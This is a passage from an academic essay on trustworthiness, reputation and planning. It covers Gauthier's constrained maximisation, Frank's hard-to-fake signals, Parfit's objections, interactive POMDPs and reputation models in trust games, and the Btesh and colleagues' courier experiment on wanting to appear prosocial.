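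This leaves out meetings in which one constrained maximiser trusts another who has misjudged her and so exploits her by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds these meetings to the model. With the payoffs above, they help constrained maximisers a little, because the pair get 1 and 0, an average of 1/2, where each would otherwise have got 1/3. The accuracy constrained maximisers need falls from about 79 per cent to 75.

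Franssen mainly objects that the argument fits only a single person joining a population that follows simple rules. Gauthier's formula takes $r$, the share of constrained maximisers, as given while one person picks her disposition. If everyone is picking at once, they have to work out $r$ too. If only one person in a hundred is a constrained maximiser, the ratio must exceed 101, so a few constrained maximisers among many straightforward ones would do badly unless exploitation were almost impossible. The argument therefore gives people a better reason to stay trustworthy where many others already are than to become trustworthy where few are.

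### Feelings that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank explains in *Passions within Reason* (1988) how someone could be trustworthy without any such calculation. A person who would feel terrible about cheating a partner has a reason not to, even if nobody would ever find out. She loses some chances to profit, but if others can tell what she is like, they will choose her for ventures where cheating would be easy.

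The signal is useful only if it is hard to fake. Frank compares it to a toad's croak, which rivals can use to judge the toad's size because a small toad can't easily produce a deep croak. In people, blushing, changes in the voice and the movements of some facial muscles are hard to control at will. If cheats could easily imitate them, people would stop paying attention to them.

Inspecting a partner also takes effort. In one of Frank's examples, two cooperators get 4 each, two defectors get 2 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0 (the payoffs from the worked example above, multiplied by six). A cooperator can give up 1 unit of payoff to inspect people until she finds another cooperator, which leaves her with 3. If she takes a partner at random instead, she can expect $4h$, where $h$ is the share of cooperators in the population. Inspecting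 is therefore worthwhile only if $h$ is below 75 per cent.

When cooperators make up less than about three-quarters of the population, they inspect potential partners, avoid the defectors and prosper, so their share grows. Above that level, they stop inspecting, and defectors do well again. The population therefore settles around this point, and trustworthy people never drive out the rest.

Guilt also makes the final act easier to explain. A borrower who would suffer more from keeping the money than from losing it repays because that is what she most wants. She would repay even if the bank destroyed its list of who had paid, whereas Carol would keep the money. Gauthier needs something stronger, because his constrained maximiser keeps her word even when breaking it would bring her more by her own standards.

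Translucency can also give ordinary agents a reason to cooperate if others can still respond. Capraro and Halpern (2016) model players who think others might detect a switch in strategy, as when a partner senses guilt or a poker player notices a change in someone's betting. Suppose a partner has probability $\alpha$ of detecting a decision to defect, and that he defects if he detects it and cooperates otherwise. With Gauthier's payoffs, defecting is then worth $(1-\alpha) + \alpha/3$, which is less than the 2/3 from cooperating if $\alpha$ is above one half. A causal decision theorist would cooperate here because her decision affects what her partner does, but she would defect if he had already made his move.

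### Being trusted and deserving it

In *Deserving Trust, II*, Critch applies this kind of reasoning to everyday life. As a boy, he noticed that his father kept every promise, so there was no need to pester him about them. Critch later wanted to deserve people's trust in the way he wanted to take one box in Newcomb's problem. Someone who knows us well can imagine how we would act in a situation before we are in it, and what she imagines us doing affects whether she trusts us.

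When someone has trusted Critch and can no longer see or punish what he does, he asks himself whether that person would still have trusted him if they had imagined this moment beforehand. He insists that this is not about having a reputation for being trustworthy. When he tells colleagues that he wants their group to be trustworthy, they often agree that they don't want to look bad, which disappoints him because he meant that the group should deserve trust.

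The difference shows when the record of someone's conduct is wrong. Suppose a bank mistakenly records a payment as a default. If the payment was Carol's, she has lost what she paid for. Bob, in her place, would produce his receipt if he wanted another loan. Dave would still have done what the lender relied on him to do. If the bank instead recorded a payment he never made, he would still owe the money. Dave's motive is close to what Adam Smith called the love of praiseworthiness, except that Dave's standard is what a particular person was counting on when she trusted him.

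Critch's question sets a stricter standard than functional decision theory. Suppose the lender gave a loan to everyone with a job and never considered what Dave in particular would do. His disposition to repay then did not get him the loan, so if he cares only about money, he can keep it under functional decision theory. Critch would still ask whether she would have lent to him if she had foreseen this, and she wouldn't have. To follow Critch here, Dave has to care about deserving trust for its own sake, or care about the lender.

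### A rational disposition and an irrational act

Parfit agrees that the man in the desert would be better off if he were trustworthy, and that it would be rational for him to make himself so, but denies that this makes the payment rational. One of his examples, which involves no observers, is Kate, a writer who wants above all to write good books. This desire makes her work rewarding, but it also leads her to work until she collapses. She would be worse off if she cared less, but on the view that happiness is what counts, each bout of overwork is still a mistake.

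His more famous example comes from Thomas Schelling's work on threats. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and the robber sees that threats are now useless. It is rational to take the drug. While it lasts, though, the man beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Gauthier answered that these acts are rational because they help to convince the robber. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) changes the story so that the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does. The mad acts then achieve nothing, but on Gauthier's view they are still rational, because they come from a disposition that is beneficial to have.

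The title refers to a case in which a man lives on an island with someone who uses a bomb to make threats. Each can tell what the other is like, so the man makes himself into someone who ignores threats, which should stop them. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other threatens to blow them both up unless he hands over a coconut. Parfit considers three rules that Gauthier might use:

| It is rational to act on a disposition if ... | The coconut | The promised reward |
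|---|---|---|
| one had good reason to expect it to make one's life better | refuse and die | pay |
| one still has reason to think that acquiring it made one's life better | hand it over, unless the disposition once saved one's life | pay |
| having it now makes one's life better | hand it over | keep the money |

Gauthier first accepted the rule in the top row and then moved to the second. The third rule doesn't require anyone to die for a coconut, but it doesn't support keeping promises when one could break them secretly and at once. The traveller gains from being trustworthy at the roadside, but once he is home, he would be better off if he stopped being trustworthy just long enough to keep the money.

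If the islander ignores all threats except disastrous ones, the other man will know which threats to make if he can see the exception. Likewise, nobody will drive home a traveller who makes an exception for promises it would be advantageous to break. The islander example also shows that predictability by itself doesn't favour decent behaviour, because it can give people reason to carry out threats as well as promises if being known to do so makes others give way.

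Gauthier also replies that someone who approves of a policy can't consistently condemn the acts it requires. Parfit answers that the policy doesn't require the acts. When the driver looks at him, the traveller needs to be disposed to pay, and the payment is an unwelcome side effect of that disposition. This seems right if the traveller can separate the two, for example by losing the disposition on the way home. If he can't, he has to pay to get the lift. Parfit would say that the lift is worth the payment, but that this doesn't make paying rational.

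Gauthier also defends the act by defending the theory that recommends it. As Darwall (2022) explains, Gauthier thinks the theory that one should always maximise utility must be revised, because people who live by it are likely to do worse by its own standard than people who accept constrained maximisation. Parfit reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if the original theory is true, its rival is false, and if the original theory is false, it gives us no reason to believe the rival. A belief can be useful without being true, as when a demon rewards people for thinking that only someone named Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally.

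McClennen's idea of resolute choice provides a different defence. A resolute person chooses the best plan she can and then carries it out because she chose it, without deciding again at each step. She does not need a drug or a hypnotist to make her follow it. If the traveller at the roadside can adopt the plan "accept the lift, then pay", and the driver can see that he will follow it, the traveller gets home for the price of the reward. This defence assumes that having chosen a plan is a reason to carry it out even after circumstances have changed in one's favour, and Parfit rejects that assumption.

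### Whether winning settles it

People who take one box often ask those who take two why they aren't rich. The philosopher David Lewis, who favoured taking both, thought the question proved little. In his view, the predictor had decided to enrich people who choose irrationally, so rational people never had a chance to get the million.

Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the predictor pays anyone who will take one box, however they reason, unlike a demon who rewards a particular belief. A causal decision theorist can reply that the player's choice still comes too late to affect the payment.

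Each side can cite a comparison that favours it. Suppose the driver in the desert is right 99 times in 100 about whether a traveller will pay. Of a hundred travellers who would pay, 99 reach town, and of a hundred who would not, only one does. Payers do far better if we count everyone who was stranded. But if we count only the people who reached town, the one who doesn't pay is $1,000 better off than each of the payers. We can't say which comparison measures rationality without first deciding whether to judge policies or single acts.

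The researcher Jesse Clifton and a co-author argue that "winning" gives little guidance in general. A rule that has worked in the past is a good guide only if the same causes still operate, and judging whether they do requires a further principle. They also mention Brian Hedden's view that a person is a different decision-maker at different times. On that view, the traveller at the roadside has good reason to bind his later self in town, but that later self has no duty to carry out a plan that no longer serves him.

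That description seems to me to fit poorly with ordinary promising. The driver did not bargain with a man who existed for only one minute at the roadside. But this is a reason to think the traveller *owes* her the money. It doesn't show that paying serves his own aims, which is what Gauthier wanted to prove. The standard in the introduction compares the choices open to an agent by how well they serve its aims. By that standard, a traveller who wants only money acts irrationally when he pays in town. The functional decision theorist has to change the standard so that it compares ways of deciding rather than choices.

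### How well people can tell

Even if that change is justified, the argument applies only where observers' beliefs depend on what the agent is really like. In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had strangers talk in groups of three for about half an hour. Each person then privately played a single prisoner's dilemma with each of the other two and predicted their choices. About 74 per cent of choices were cooperative. Predictions of cooperation were right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for random guesses, and predictions of defection were right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent.

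So the participants could partly tell cooperators from defectors, but these figures imply that they expected about 89 per cent of the cooperators to cooperate and about 60 per cent of the defectors to do so too. If constrained maximisers had acted on judgements like these, $p$ would have been about 0.79 and $q$ about 0.6, a ratio of 1.3. With 74 per cent cooperators and the payoffs used above, Gauthier's condition requires a ratio of about 2.4, so defecting would have had a higher expected payoff. The calculation is rough because some of the cooperators may have meant to cooperate whatever they expected from their partners.

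Judging strangers' honesty from a single statement is harder still. In 2006 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from more than 24,000 judges and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A driver with that accuracy would still give the dying traveller a reason to be someone who pays, because his chance of rescue would be 54 per cent if he was and 46 per cent if he wasn't. Dave needs a lender who is right 75 per cent of the time, so that accuracy would not be enough for him.

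Parfit notes that Gauthier later gave up the claim that we can't deceive others. Gauthier suggested instead that the benefits of being able to promise sincerely would outweigh the burden of keeping promises one could have broken. Parfit replies that if an insincere promise works just as well, the only benefits he finds in sincerity are peace of mind and a good conscience.

Observers can judge people more accurately when they know them well or have a record of their past conduct. But a lender would see the same payments from Bob as from Dave, so she couldn't tell from these records which of them would pay after moving abroad.

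## Whether predicting others' actions is enough

Alice and Bob both want the second loan purely for the money, but only Bob thinks about what the lender will believe. If Alice's record of who repaid and who got another loan works as well as Bob's method, an agent with only material aims never has to think about its reputation, even though its reputation affects what it gets.

### Lenders who think differently and act alike

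If all that matters after an act $a$ is the lender's response $r$, the borrower's expected utility is

$$EU(a) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid a)\,U(a, r)$$

Kadane and Larkey's argument in the introduction implies that anyone who knew $P(r \mid a)$ from another source could ignore the lender's mind. This also holds for longer dealings if $r$ stands for a whole sequence of responses.

Two models of another agent are behaviourally equivalent if they predict the same behaviour in every situation that could arise. Suppose a lender grants a second loan if it is at least two-thirds sure that the borrower is reliable. Reliable borrowers are twice as likely as opportunists to pay on time and half as likely to pay late, and only opportunists default.

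| Starting belief | After payment on time | After late payment | After default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.33, refuses | 0.11, refuses | 0, refuses |
| 0.6 | 0.75, lends | 0.43, refuses | 0, refuses |
| 0.9 | 0.95, lends | 0.82, lends | 0, refuses |

If Bob is choosing only between paying on time and defaulting, the last two lenders are the same to him, as is any other lender whose starting belief is above 0.5. A lender whose starting belief is below 0.5 will refuse him whatever he does. So although the lender could have any of infinitely many starting beliefs, Bob needs only the probability that its starting belief is above 0.5.

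Rathnasabapathy, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2006), in *Exact solutions of interactive POMDPs using behavioral equivalence*, used this kind of grouping to reduce an infinite set of possible states of mind to a finite one, which let them solve some planning problems exactly. Pynadath and Marsella (2007) also merged models that predict different behaviour if the difference doesn't affect the planner's payoff. For example, Bob can treat a lender who refuses by letter the same as one who refuses by telephone.

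The grouping depends on what Bob might do. If he is also considering paying late, he has to separate lenders that start above 0.8 from those that start between 0.5 and 0.8. To draw these lines, he must first work out how each lender would respond. As *Utilizing partial policies for identifying equivalence* points out, checking whether two models are equivalent means solving both and comparing their complete plans, which grow exponentially with the number of steps. If a lender sees one of two things each month, a ten-month plan has 1,023 decision points.

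Behavioural equivalence therefore means that Bob can ignore what the lender believes once he knows how it will respond, but he may still need to consider its beliefs to predict that response.

### The south door and the free T-shirts

Ho and colleagues use a story about lunch to illustrate the difference between predicting people and influencing them. Harold wants food from a Lebanese truck that he saw in the north car park this morning, but it has since moved to the south one. His friend Grace can predict that he will go north by reasoning about his false belief, but she could also predict it if she had noticed that he always goes to the last place he saw the truck. A person can therefore pass a standard test of theory of mind without having a theory of mind.

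Now Grace wants to get Harold to the truck. Suppose he uses the south door only when he thinks the truck is in the south car park. If she sees him use that door, she has an excellent sign of where he is going. But urging him to use it won't help, because he will walk out and turn north. She should tell him to look out of the south window so that he sees the truck.

Alice could make the same kind of mistake with her record of loans. Suppose her lender gives second loans to everyone with a steady job and no one else, whether or not they repaid the first. Of a hundred borrowers, fifty have steady jobs and forty-five of those repay, while only five of the fifty without jobs do. Nine in ten of the people who repaid then got another loan, compared with one in ten of those who defaulted. If Alice has no job, she may pay 100 dollars because she expects a 90 per cent chance of another loan, when she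 has no chance. She could have seen this from a record that included jobs, but she would have had to know that jobs mattered.

Alice lacks knowledge of causes here, and she could get it without thinking about beliefs. If she persuaded some borrowers to toss a coin to decide whether to repay, she would find that repaying made no difference to the lender's behaviour. She would then have a causal model of that behaviour that contained nothing about the lender's mind. Ho and colleagues compare theory of mind with records of correlations, so the south door case isn't evidence against a causal model of this kind.

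Their next example is harder to handle without beliefs. Grace wants Harold to find the truck without tipping off their officemate Luke, so she tells Harold there are free T-shirts in the south car park. Both men will believe her, but only Harold wants a T-shirt, so only he will go. Past records would contain few, if any, cases of people finding a Lebanese truck by hearing about T-shirts, and no one could test the plan in an experiment without first thinking of it. Grace can invent it because she knows in general how beliefs and desires combine to produce actions.

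Reasoning about beliefs also reduces how much there is to learn. Suppose ten kinds of evidence can change the lender's opinion of Bob, and that opinion affects five of its decisions, such as the size of a loan and the interest rate. Learning how each kind of evidence affects each decision would mean learning fifty relationships, while learning how the evidence affects the lender's opinion and how that opinion affects each decision would mean learning fifteen. The psychologist Andrew Whiten made a similar point in 1996 about how to tell whether an animal reads minds or only behaviour. If Bob has seen a receipt get somebody a loan, he can predict that it would also get them a lower rate, without having seen that happen. He will be wrong if the people who set the rates use different files from the people who approve the loans.

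Ho and colleagues also discuss habits, in which a person repeats whatever has worked before without predicting anything. If Harold smiles whenever Grace uses a certain phrase, she may start using it more often without thinking about why. Habits take little thought, but they can persist after a person has stopped wanting the result, as when Alice repaid out of habit while moving abroad.

Ho and colleagues suggest that people use all three methods, and keep theory of mind mainly for new goals and unusual situations because it takes more effort. Some evidence supports this, since giving people something else to think about can make them worse at managing the impression they create. But it is often hard to tell by observing someone which method they are using, which Ho and colleagues list as an open question.

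### A crow, a sheep and a jewel

*Social Planning* (Pearce, Meadows and colleagues, 2014) tested a planning program on eight stories in the style of Aesop. In one, a crow has an apple of medium value, and a sheep has a valuable jewel that it thinks is worthless. The sheep wants the apple but assumes the crow would consider it unfair to trade it for the jewel. So the crow remarks that the jewel must be worth about as much as an apple. The sheep thinks the crow is a fool and trades the jewel for the apple.

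To find this plan, the program has to draw conclusions from the sheep's point of view. The sheep now thinks the crow gives both objects a medium value, so it should also expect the crow to accept the trade. Pearce and colleagues ran the program 50 times on each story, with and without the ability to make such inferences. The program found a plan in 393 of the 400 runs with this ability, though 86 of those plans relied on an animal doing something it had little reason to do. It found a plan in 193 runs without the ability, and most of the failures came after it had tried every plan it could still construct.

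This is good evidence that a planner built around beliefs works badly if it can't reason about them fully. It is weaker evidence against Alice's method, because Pearce and colleagues didn't replace the missing inferences with a forecast of the animals' actions. They had also written the stories to call for this kind of planning.

### Adding other minds to the state of the world

A more general way to plan around other people's beliefs starts from the Markov decision process. In this model, the agent acts and receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. If the agent can't see the state, the model is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, and the agent keeps a probability for each possible state and updates these after every observation.

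Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, turned this into the interactive POMDP by counting other agents' minds as part of the state. With one other agent, $j$, the states that agent $i$ has to consider are

$$IS_i = S \times M_j$$

where $S$ is the set of physical states and $M_j$ is the set of possible models of $j$. A model can include what $j$ believes, what it wants, what it can do and what it can observe. For Bob, one such state might be "I have paid, and the lender is two-thirds sure that I am reliable".

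The lender may have a model of Bob that includes his beliefs about the lender, and so on without end. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop this by giving each agent a level. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world, and a level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 models of others. In general,

$$IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1}$$

A lender needs level 1 to reason about what type of borrower Bob is, and Bob needs level 2 to work out the lender's opinion of him.

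After each step, Bob updates his probabilities for the physical state and the lender's mind together. If he did $a_i$ and then observed $o_i$, his new probability for physical state $s'$ and model $m'$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{s,m} b(s,m) \sum_{a_j} P(a_j \mid m)\,T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\,O_i(o_i \mid s', a_i, a_j) \sum_{o_j} O_j(o_j \mid s', a_i, a_j)\,\mathbf{1}[m \to m']$$

He starts from his old probability $b(s,m)$ for each combination of physical state and model. For each model, he works out what the lender would have done, how likely the new physical state would then be, and how likely his actual observation would be. He then considers each observation the lender might have made. The last term is 1 if the lender's act and that observation would have changed the lender's mind from $m$ to $m'$, and 0 otherwise.

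Suppose Bob pays on time, but his bank loses one payment in ten, and the lender treats a lost payment as a default. There is then a 10 per cent chance that the lender thinks he defaulted. The lender sends a reminder to everyone it thinks has defaulted and, by mistake, to one in twenty of the people it thinks have paid. If Bob gets a reminder, the probability that the lender thinks he defaulted rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69 per cent, so he should look for his receipt. In an interactive POMDP, an agent can change another's beliefs only through what the other observes, so Bob has to show the lender evidence that he paid.

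Rewards can depend on the models of others as well as on physical states, so the framework can represent Carol's preferences too. But it doesn't assume that anyone shares them, and Bob can use it purely to get a loan.

Its main difficulty is how much computation it needs. To predict what the lender will do, Bob has to solve the lender's planning problem for each model he thinks possible, and if those models include models of him, he has to solve those too. With $M$ models at each level, planning at level $l$ takes about as much work as solving $M^l$ ordinary POMDPs. If $M$ is 10, that is 10 problems at level 1 and 1,000 at level 3. The models also multiply over time, because each possible observation can leave the lender with a different belief. With two possible observations a month, one starting model can become 1,024 in ten months.

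In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduce the work of keeping track of beliefs by following a random sample of possible states of mind at each level instead of all of them. This doesn't reduce the number of plans that an agent has to compare.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compared their method with one that treats the other agent's actions as random noise. In their example, two players must each find out which of two doors hides a tiger, and either player can disturb the tiger by opening a door. A player who modelled the other's reasoning could expect to do at least as well as one who treated the other's actions as noise. But this noise doesn't depend on what has happened so far, so it is a much cruder forecast than Alice's, which distinguishes borrowers who have paid from those who haven't.

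### Replacing a model of a mind with a score

*Maximizing Expected Impact in an Agent Reputation Network* (Rens, Nayak and Meyer, 2018) proposed a simpler framework called RepNet. Each agent tracks what it thinks the agents think of one another, instead of modelling everything that others believe. It records each of these opinions as a number between −1 and 1, called an image. An agent's reputation is an average of others' images of it, and it affects what the agent can achieve. For example, an offer to trade might succeed with probability 0.1 if the agent making it has a reputation of −0.6, and with probability 0.9 if its reputation is 0.6.

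Images rise and fall with how agents treat one another. In the version that Maoujoud and Rens (2020) built and tested in *Reputation-driven Decision-making in Networks of Stochastic Agents*, a good image falls more after an expected harm than it rises after an equal expected benefit. For example, an image of 0.5 rises to 0.7 after an expected benefit of 0.4, but falls to −0.1 after an expected harm of the same size.

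An agent calculates a reputation by multiplying each image by its own image of the agent who holds it. If Bob's image of the lender is −0.5 and he believes the lender's image of him is also −0.5, the product is +0.25, so the lender's dislike improves Bob's estimate of his reputation. Rens and colleagues justify this by treating agents with a bad image as deliberately misleading. That might make sense if Bob is deciding whether to believe gossip about somebody else. But if he is predicting whether the lender will give him a loan, its low opinion of him counts against him even if he thinks badly of it.

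Maoujoud and Rens ran two small tests. In the first, a buyer could offer to trade with a seller who refused every offer for 20 steps, accepted every offer for 60, and then refused again for 20. The buyer learned to make fewer offers when the seller was refusing and more when it was accepting. It adapted noticeably faster when it also assumed that the seller's answers depended on the buyer's reputation.

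That assumption was false, because the seller followed a timetable and had no opinion of the buyer. The score probably helped because it moved with the seller's recent behaviour, which gave the buyer a second way to notice changes. The test shows that tracking a reputation can help a planner adapt, but it can't show that modelling another agent's beliefs helps, since the seller had none.

In the second test, one of three traders learned from its own dealings which of the other two would accept its offers, and it changed partners when they swapped roles. It then watched the other two trade without taking part. Its preferred partner refused every offer, while the other trader accepted every offer. The observer lowered its preferred partner's reputation and raised the other trader's, but it would still have chosen the same partner, because its plans took account of its own reputation and direct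 experience but not of others' reputations. Maoujoud and Rens suggest adding the other party's reputation to the planning model, which would make the model harder to design. They describe their tests as a proof of concept, and whether the method would work in large networks is an open question.

### Ten rounds of trust

In *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange*, Hula, Montague and Dayan (2018) kept the nested beliefs and looked for a faster way to plan with them. In their game, an investor gets 20 units in each of ten rounds and can send any number of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee decides how much to return.

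Players differ in how guilty they feel about getting more than their partner. If the investor sends all 20, the trustee has 60 and can share it equally or keep everything. Keeping it all is worth $60 - 60\alpha$ to her, where $\alpha$ measures her guilt, and sharing it is worth 30, so in the last round she keeps it all if $\alpha$ is below one half. The investor doesn't know $\alpha$ and has to judge it from what the trustee returns.

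Hula and colleagues number the levels differently from Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi. In their numbering, a level-0 player thinks about what her partner is like, a level-1 player also thinks about what her partner thinks of her, and a level-2 player goes one step further. They prove that a level-0 trustee gains nothing by planning ahead. She doesn't expect her returns to change how the investor plays, so she does whatever suits her best in each round. A level-1 trustee can see that generous returns will make the investor trust her. In simulations, she often returned more than a fair share early on, and if her guilt was only moderate, she exploited the investor later.

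Alice wouldn't necessarily play like the level-0 trustee. If she had watched enough games, she could have noticed that investors send more after generous returns, and could coax them in the same way without knowing what they were thinking.

Thinking more deeply about the partner helped only if the player also planned far enough ahead. A level-0 investor kept believing the trustee was generous until almost the end of the game, while a level-2 investor who planned seven rounds ahead stayed suspicious and cut her investments soon after the trustee became greedy. But a level-2 investor who planned only two rounds ahead was exploited for nearly the whole game by a trustee who planned seven rounds ahead.

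The planner works by simulation. It draws a type for the partner from its current beliefs, plays out an imaginary game, and records the result. It repeats this thousands of times, simulating promising moves more often. Earlier work had looked only two rounds ahead, and at that depth the new method was about 200 times faster. Some of the speedup came from a form of behavioural equivalence. Because a level-0 trustee acts like one who doesn't think about her partner, a level-1 investor has no advantage over a level-0 one, so Hula and colleagues could treat the two investors as the same.

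They then fitted the model to games played by 195 pairs of people. Each choice had five options, so guessing at random would give the actual choice a probability of 0.2. The model gave it about 0.31, as a geometric mean over each player's choices. It also fitted the trustees better than chance, which an earlier version had not reliably done.

But beating random guesses is a weak test, because a simple rule such as "investors send more after a generous return" might predict people's choices equally well. Hula and colleagues accept that a long enough list of separate states for the partner could in principle replace the nested beliefs. They prefer nested beliefs because brain-imaging studies have found differences between people who seem to reason at different depths, and because the results are easier to interpret.

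### When a forecast is enough

Alice's forecast is enough if it covers what would happen after each action she might take, and if the lender keeps learning about her and responding to her in the same way. Many dealings meet these conditions. For example, if a bank refuses anyone who has missed two payments, a borrower who knows the rule gains nothing by considering what the bank thinks of her.

A forecast becomes less reliable when the only change is in what others find out, as with the misfiled payment in the introduction or a merger that gives the lender another bank's records. Bob can still make a reasonable guess, because he knows how the new evidence should affect the lender's belief and how the lender acts on that belief.

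A simple record is also hard to use when players interact over several rounds. In the simplified trust game, each round allows five investments and five returns, or 25 combinations, so there are up to 15,625 possible histories after three rounds, and Alice will rarely find one in her record that exactly matches her own. A player who assumes that her partner is judging which of three types she belongs to can summarise the whole history in two numbers, the partner's probabilities for two of the types.

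A good enough forecaster might learn to summarise histories in the same way. If its summary also changed correctly in response to a receipt that was new to it, the forecaster would differ little from a model of the lender's belief, and the disagreement would be partly about what to call it.

The most useful test would compare three planners with the same material goal, past games, planning horizon and computing time. One would forecast actions from the history and its own choices, one would keep a reputation score, and one would model nested beliefs. Unlike the seller with the timetable, their partners would need to form opinions and act on them. After training, the experimenter would change only what the partners could observe, for example by hiding some payments or letting players show receipts, and then compare the planners' earnings.

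The forecaster should have data from games in which players chose some of their moves at random, so that it doesn't fail just because it mistook a correlation for a cause. Some partners should also form opinions in ways the nested planner doesn't expect, since otherwise it would start with correct knowledge that the other methods had to learn. If the forecaster did badly at first but caught up after a few rounds under the new conditions, modelling beliefs would save time and avoid early mistakes. If it needed new data after every change, Bob's method would be worth the extra effort wherever people often find new ways of learning about one another.

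## How planning changes when an agent wants to be seen in a certain way

Carol is moving abroad and wants nothing from the lender except a good opinion. To plan, she has to estimate what the lender will believe after each thing she might do, and weigh that against her money. A forecast of the lender's actions, however good, can't replace that estimate. Psychologists have modeled this kind of planning and compared the models with what adults and children do.

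### A target for someone else's belief

In *Taking others for granted*, Btesh and colleagues give an agent three things to weigh when she chooses an action $a$:

$$U(a) = \alpha R_{\text{own}}(a) + \beta R_{\text{other}}(a) - \delta\, D_{KL}(p_a \,\|\, \rho)$$

The first term is the agent's own reward, weighted by her self-interest $\alpha$. The second is the other person's reward, weighted by how much she cares about that person, $\beta$. The third concerns what the other person thinks $\beta$ is. $p_a$ is the belief about $\beta$ that the other person would hold after the action, $\rho$ is the belief the agent wants them to hold, and $\delta$ is how much she minds a difference between the two. An agent with a $\beta$ of zero and a large $\delta$ doesn't care about the other person but badly wants to look as if she does.

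$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, \rho) = \sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{\rho(x)}$$

To measure how far the other person's beliefs are from those the agent wants them to hold, we divide the probability they give each possibility $x$ by the probability the agent wants them to give it, and take the logarithm. We then average the results, weighted by the other person's probabilities. The average is zero if the two sets of probabilities match, and large if the other person gives substantial probability to something the agent wanted them to rule out.

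Btesh and colleagues apply this to a courier. A sender asks her to take a letter to a friend in another village, but the detour will make her late for a meeting. The sender thinks the courier might be prosocial ($\beta = 1$), adversarial ($\beta = -1$) or neither ($\beta = 0$), and initially assigns these probabilities of 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70. If the courier wants the sender to assign 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 instead, the divergence is 1.74.

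There are three roads, and the sender sees only which one the courier takes. The long road goes through the friend's village, so it shows that she is delivering the letter, which is worth 4 to the sender. The short road shows that she isn't, which is worth 0. On the middle road she might or might not deliver it, so the sender counts that road as worth 2. The sender then updates by the formula

$$p_a(x) \propto e^{\,x R_{\text{other}}(a)}\, p(x)$$

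If the courier takes the long road, we multiply the 0.15 for "prosocial" by $e^4$, which is about 54.6, to get 8.19. The 0.70 for "neither" is unchanged, and the 0.15 for "adversarial" shrinks to 0.003. Dividing each by the total of 8.89 gives a probability of 0.92 for "prosocial" and 0.08 for "neither". The divergence falls from 1.74 to 0.06.

The formula gives the wrong result for the short road. The payoff there is 0, and $e^0$ is 1, so the sender trusts the courier as much as before, even after watching the courier ignore her request. Since none of the payoffs is negative, no road can lower the sender's trust.

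The derivation leaves out a step. Bayes' rule needs the probability that each type of courier would take this road *rather than the others*. A prosocial courier would seldom take the short road, so taking it should count against her. The printed formula considers how much each type would like the result but drops the comparison with the other roads. We can put the comparison back by assuming that the courier gives her own reward a weight of 1, and that the three roads are worth 0, 1.5 and 3 to her:

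| Road | "Prosocial" after the printed formula | "Prosocial" after a full Bayesian update |
|---|---|---|
| Long, shows delivery | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Middle, leaves it unclear | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| Short, shows no delivery | 0.15 | 0.04 |

Btesh and colleagues give the same formula for the computer-controlled senders in their experiment. If the program followed this formula, participants could not have seen anyone's trust fall after a missed delivery, leaving aside how the researchers varied the senders' certainty.

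### Ninety-nine couriers

The model leads to three predictions about someone who wants others to think her prosocial.

- She should make less effort for a person who already thinks so, because there is little divergence left to remove.
- She should make less effort for a person who has made up her mind. If the sender gives "prosocial" one chance in a million, multiplying that by 55 still leaves it at about one in 18,000.
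- When nobody can see her, her reputation should give her no reason to make an effort, since the divergence will be the same whatever she does.

If she cared only about the sender's reward, none of this would matter, because the letter is worth 4 to the sender in every case.

Btesh and colleagues did not preregister these predictions. They recruited 99 British and American adults online to play the courier. A sender's face, from very unhappy to very happy, showed how much she trusted the courier, and her colour showed how readily she changed her mind. Participants first made fifty practice journeys, seeing after each one how the sender and their boss reacted. They then made ten single journeys: nine with the sender present, one for each combination of three levels of trust and three of certainty, and one with the sender absent. The analysis used only these ten.

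The next table compares the delivery rates with the reduction in divergence that the courier in the worked example would gain by taking the long road instead of the short one.

| Sender's trust | Gain, printed formula | Gain, full update | Participants who delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.9 | 2.3 | 77% |
| Moderate | 1.7 | 1.9 | 79% |
| High | 0.1 | 0.9 | 50% |

People were much less likely to do the favour for a sender who already trusted them. They delivered for 79 per cent of senders who changed their minds easily, 69 per cent of those who were more certain and 63 per cent of those who never changed their minds. People arrived at work much earlier when the sender was absent.

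The pattern fits the first prediction well, but the missing step in the formula could have exaggerated it. If the practice journeys taught participants that a trusting sender stays happy however they treat her, they had good reason to neglect her. If the trusting sender could lose trust, the courier would still gain less from doing her a favour than from doing one for the other senders, but about ten times as much as the printed formula implies.

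The middle road helps separate concern for the sender from concern for the sender's opinion, because the sender never found out whether the participant chose to deliver there. Somebody who cared only about looking good would never deliver on that road, since it would delay them without changing what the sender saw. Participants often did deliver there, and the fitted model also assigns them some concern for the sender on average, so they were not just managing impressions.

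The full model accounted for 62 per cent of the variation in choices. This fell to 25 per cent when Btesh and colleagues removed the presentational goal, and to 54 per cent when they removed concern for the sender's reward. The full model accounted for 76 per cent of the variation in one group, of 49 people, but only 22 per cent in the other, of 50. Yet the second group most clearly gave up on distrustful senders who would never change their minds, as the second prediction implies.

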